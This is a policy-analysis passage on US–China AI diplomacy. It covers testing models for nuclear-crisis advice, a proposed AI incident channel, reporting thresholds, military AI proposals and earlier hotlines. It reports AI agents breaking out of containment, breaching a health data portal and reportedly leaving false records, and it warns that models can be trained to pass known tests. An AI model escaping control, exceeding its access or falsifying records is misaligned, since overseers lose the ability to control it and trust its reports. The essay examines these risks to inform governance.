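The hardest part would be deciding what counts as a pass. A crisis often has no correct answer, and a model that never recommended a threat might be useless for deterrence. Developers could also train a model to do well on a known set of questions without making it safer in other situations. Unless inspectors could see the results, each government would have to trust the other's claim that its systems had passed. CSIS and Scale AI also have an interest in the idea, since they build these tests. But Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026)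 doesn't present the benchmark as a way to approve models for nuclear decisions, which the company thinks AI should not make.

It's unclear whether either country already requires such tests, since either military may have internal requirements that outsiders can't see. China's compulsory chatbot tests don't apply to the PLA, and the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons don't cover a program that only advises a commander. The American commitment to keep a human in the loop doesn't specify how to test the software that informs that person.

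The US and Chinese militaries could each start testing their own AI systems without an agreement, because Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and prompts. Each military could run these in its own language and repeat each question enough times to see whether the advice was stable.

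## Can talks and an incident channel lower the risk?

If Chinese officials find an American AI agent in their radar network, they need a message from Washington to learn that it got there by mistake. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The channel could reduce the risk of accidental escalation, though probably only modestly, if each government learns quickly of accidents at its own companies and has already decided who may report them. Neither has said publicly who that would be. China has left some American calls unanswered in past crises, and at least once it chose not to answer, so a better telephone line wouldn't have helped in that case.

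### The talks so far

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first session in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the two governments never held a second session, and the talks lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

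Anthropic's Mythos model probably did a lot to revive the talks. In spring 2026 it found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Until then, American officials had mostly talked about keeping their lead over China. But Chinese companies were not far behind, and they often publish their models' weights, which criminals could use. An American lead would do little to protect against that. AI safety was on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing in May, but the two governments did not settle on a mechanism until September.

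On 20 September Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the Americans proposed a channel for sharing information about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI. The ministry presumably didn't count the earlier talks in Geneva because the new ones belong to a separate process, the regular trade consultations. Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the channel later that week.

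In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would go on competing but had to work together to avoid misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the dialogue to cover testing methods and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Trade, Taiwan and Iran were also on the agenda. The next day Trump announced the "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. A three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin on the same trip produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks.

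It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. Bessent told CNBC in September that officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months, according to the Hong Kong outlet Now Finance. But five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next session as due in November, and the Taiwanese United Daily News gave the date as 27 November. As of early December, there seems to be no public report that it took place or produced anything. Officials may have met quietly, since Chinese state media gave few details of the September session either. Still, both governments would have good reason to announce a working channel, so one probably doesn't exist yet. The presidents' next chance to announce one is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

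### Two accounts of each meeting

The governments described their agreements differently:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents, joint prevention of "misuse and abuse", and AI under human control |
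| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions (Bessent) and "joint guardrails" (Trump) | Closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks, and AI under human control |

The September wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese texts that Lonergan and Xinhua quoted.

The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but Chinese state media kept writing "AI". The difference may only be a preference in wording, but it might also affect what the channel covers. The Chinese account refers to "misuse and abuse", which is broader than Bessent's list of risks and could easily include a forged video of Xi. Chinese officials might therefore use the channel to demand that Washington have such a video taken down, while the Americans who answered might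 think the channel wasn't meant for that.

The Shenzhen accounts differ more, because the Chinese one leaves out military decisions. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported Xi's remarks on AI in one sentence, between passages on crime and trade. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether Bessent's rule would let a commander approve a whole operation once or require approval of each strike.

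### What would count as an incident?

The September announcement didn't say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

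In a recent case, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required the United States to warn China, but Chan's probably wouldn't have unless the breach had disrupted care or caused heavy losses.

With a high threshold, the two sides might not use the channel for years, and the first message would come from people who had never practised. A low threshold would give them practice, but officials might start ignoring the messages, and each government would have to admit to many embarrassing failures. The two sides could avoid some of these problems by setting two thresholds, with technical staff exchanging messages about minor intrusions and only the worst cases going to political leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical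 systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

The Chinese side seems to have considered similar questions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It called for the governments to define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, then agree which incidents to report, how fast, and with what information. It also called for an agreed response when a government failed to report. Such a response would go further than a voluntary confidence-building measure, and it's hard to see who would decide that a government had broken the rule.

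### Who answers, and how fast?

For a warning to prevent a mistaken retaliation, all of this has to happen in time:

1. The company notices that its AI system has escaped or misbehaved.
2. The company tells its own government.
3. The government decides to warn the other one.
4. Someone on the other side answers and understands the message.
5. The other side's leaders hear about it and believe it.

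Suppose each step has an 80% chance of working if the earlier steps worked (an invented figure, for illustration). The warning would then succeed about 33% of the time. A perfect hotline would fix only step 4, raising the chance of success to about 41%.

The United States looks weaker at step 2. Triolo says that before the two governments can warn each other, both need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. China's four-hour rule for serious network incidents already covers part of this, but the United States has no federal equivalent for AI. California's law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report goes to the state's emergency office, not to the federal government. The law counts an escaped model as a loss of control only if it has killed or injured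 someone.

China looks weaker at step 3 because its officials usually wait for the top leadership to settle on a response, which can take days. The leadership could reduce this delay by approving a few messages in advance. A duty officer could then confirm, without asking anyone, that an AI agent had escaped from a Chinese company, for example, and that engineers were trying to stop it. The message would not have to say who was to blame. It is unclear whether Xi would delegate even that much authority.

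Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo suggests having technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies run it. The side receiving an alert would at least need to know when to expect the next message. Otherwise it might take a few hours of silence as a sign that the alert was a trick.

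Preventing some of these incidents would be better than reporting them. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would be harder to negotiate than incident reporting, because it would mean changing domestic rules. Release requirements would also not cover accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

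### Sisson's and Jiang's proposals

The channel that Bessent and He discussed is civilian. In September Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals for the military side in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). According to The Straits Times, both take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 and that helps inform official discussions. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

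Sisson's main rule is that only humans should have the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Sisson worries that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control.

Jiang would forbid AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also add protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might automatically respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack. With a hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.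 The last message may be the most useful, because officials can truthfully send it within minutes.

Both proposals address nuclear command, but under either one an American or Chinese officer could still order an AI-assisted attack on the other side's nuclear command system. The target's leaders would have at least as much reason to panic as if a machine had started the attack.

The two proposals differ more on civilian infrastructure. Sisson's rule would allow a human to order an attack on a power grid. Jiang's protections could put the grid off limits whoever gave the order, depending on how negotiators wrote them. A ban on attacking certain targets would also be somewhat easier to check, because investigators can find an intruder in a hospital's network but usually can't tell whether a person or a program decided to send it. But both militaries would have to give up more. American agencies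 have accused Chinese hackers of preparing to sabotage American power and water systems, and the United States presumably wants similar options in China.

Sisson's rule seems the more likely of the two to be accepted, since neither side would have to give up a target. Xiao, of Tsinghua, has also backed Sisson's earlier suggestion to begin talks by building a hierarchy of risks.

### What happened to earlier hotlines and agreements

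On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. The two countries had agreed in 1998 to meet regularly about maritime safety, but American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official in authority. China held the crew for 11 days and released them after Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry". The agreement didn't prevent the collision or help much afterwards, but the two governments avoided a military conflict.

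In 2008 China and the United States agreed to set up a Defense Telephone Link between their defence ministries. The link failed to connect the two sides at an important moment in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart. China declined the call and later said that Washington hadn't created the right atmosphere for one.

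Beijing has also suspended talks in protest. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, it cancelled several military dialogues, including the maritime safety meetings, and restored them only after the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023. Suspending talks is a safer way to protest than firing missiles, although China did both in 2022, but it tends to close channels when the two sides most need them. Triolo thinks an AI incident channel could remain useful during periods of tension. China's record suggests the channel would need some protection against suspension, such as a promise to keep the technical line open when political talks stop.

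The 2015 agreement against stealing trade secrets online, which also set up a hotline and regular ministerial meetings, had a more mixed result. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply by 2016, but the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

The Cold War provides a better example. In June 1967, after Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the fighting. The short message was useful because Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but couldn't tell what they were there to do.

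A US–Soviet agreement of 1971 is even closer to the proposed AI channel. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk nuclear war. They also promised to report signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if these could create such a risk. A similar US–Chinese promise would cover the agent in the radar network, and it would let the victim report the incident without waiting for the other side to admit responsibility.

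The following year the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required their ships to keep clear of each other's formations, stop practising attacks by aiming guns and missiles at one another, and signal dangerous manoeuvres. Officers met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the agreement held up during the 1973 Middle East war, when both fleets crowded into the Mediterranean.

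The naval agreement had some advantages that an AI agreement would lack. A captain can see another ship and photograph a violation, whereas an AI agent may leave false records, as OpenAI's agents reportedly did at Hugging Face. Both navies had also already had the same collisions and near misses. China and the United States may now be getting closer to that kind of shared experience with AI, since both Moonshot and OpenAI have had systems break out of containment.

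### Why China is wary of crisis rules

American officials tend to see rules for close encounters as obviously good, but Chinese officials often see them as permission for the United States to keep operating near China. The United States regularly sends ships and surveillance aircraft close to the Chinese coast, and rules that prevent collisions would make it safer to continue. Chinese critics say such rules are like seat belts for speeding drivers. In 2023 Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said that countries could avoid incidents by looking after their own waters and airspace.

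This argument makes sense from Beijing's point of view. If the danger of a collision discourages some patrols, removing it helps the side that patrols. The United States replies that international law allows the patrols and that they will continue anyway, so leaving the danger in place mostly puts both crews at risk.

China hasn't rejected such rules altogether. It agreed with the United States on standards for encounters at sea in 2014 and on similar ones for the air in 2015. The Pentagon still counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023. It reported fewer after military talks resumed. The talks may have helped, or better relations may have led to both the talks and the drop in risky intercepts.

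The same objection applies more strongly to AI agents. A patrol aircraft can fly legally in international airspace, but the United States could not defend an AI agent spying inside a Chinese government network on those grounds. If Washington reported that one of its spying agents had accidentally entered a radar system, and Beijing thanked it for the warning, Beijing would seem to be accepting the spying.

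The governments could avoid this by starting with accidents at companies. According to Now Finance, Bessent has blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's management. Blaming a company would make it easier for the US government to report a similar accident without admitting that it had done anything itself. A channel limited to company accidents would be easier to agree on, but it wouldn't cover the intelligence and military AI agents that are most likely to end up in a radar network.

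### Agencies, copied models and chips

The officials who run the talks don't control the systems most likely to cause a nuclear crisis. Bessent and He oversee economic policy. China's Foreign Ministry handles diplomacy on military AI but doesn't command the PLA. The U.S. government splits responsibility for the issue among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. A warning about a military network might therefore reach a ministry that has no authority to contact the base involved.

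The advantage of running the AI talks through the trade consultations is that officials hold these consultations often and both presidents want them to succeed. But a trade dispute could then harm the AI talks, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

American accusations of distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers, also make cooperation harder. An American laboratory might hesitate to explain how it tests a model because doing so could help a company it thinks is stealing from it. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether exchanging testing methods was meant to make Chinese models safer or to gather evidence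 against them.

Chips are the most immediate dispute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two countries' leaders and threatened countermeasures.

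Beijing has held back so far, and on 24 November it extended a pause on its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony. Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a Party congress in 2027, which gives him a reason to be patient. The AI talks and the chip dispute have also stayed fairly separate, which may help. According to Infostart, Reuters reported that the September meeting didn't cover American export controls on chips. If China began to demand chips in return for warnings about accidents, the incident channel would probably not last long.

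### The case against talks

Some people who broadly support talks also have doubts about them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to give much away. McGuire still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

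Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel wouldn't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and that neither has a way to enforce anything. The United States would therefore lose little in the race by taking part, even if China used the talks to stall or look responsible while it catches up, as a more hostile critic would say. People who want governments to slow AI down could make the opposite complaint, that an incident channel lets both presidents appear to be dealing with the danger while the race continues. That is a fair criticism of Trump's "joint guardrails" as they stand, but it isn't a reason to refuse a warning about an escaped agent.

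Secrecy is also a problem. A convincing warning might explain how an agent broke in, and the other side could use the same method elsewhere. Triolo says how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The sender could give only the kind of details Qi suggested and leave out the flaw the agent exploited, but this would make the warning less convincing.

The speed of automated combat is a harder problem. CNAS (2021) described fears in both countries that combat could become too fast for people to control, which Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". If two automated systems can damage each other's networks in seconds, a phone call would come too late. Sisson's rule would help, because requiring a human to authorise an attack would also leave time for a call. The channel and the rule would work better together than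 either would alone.

The last danger is false confidence. Leaders who expect a warning after every accident will wrongly conclude that none occurred when an American company fails to notice one. The governments could reduce this risk by promising less at first, such as to report only the accidents they know about, and by practising. Operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline sent test messages every hour. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Even a daily test message would show within a few weeks whether each side had someone on duty to answer it.
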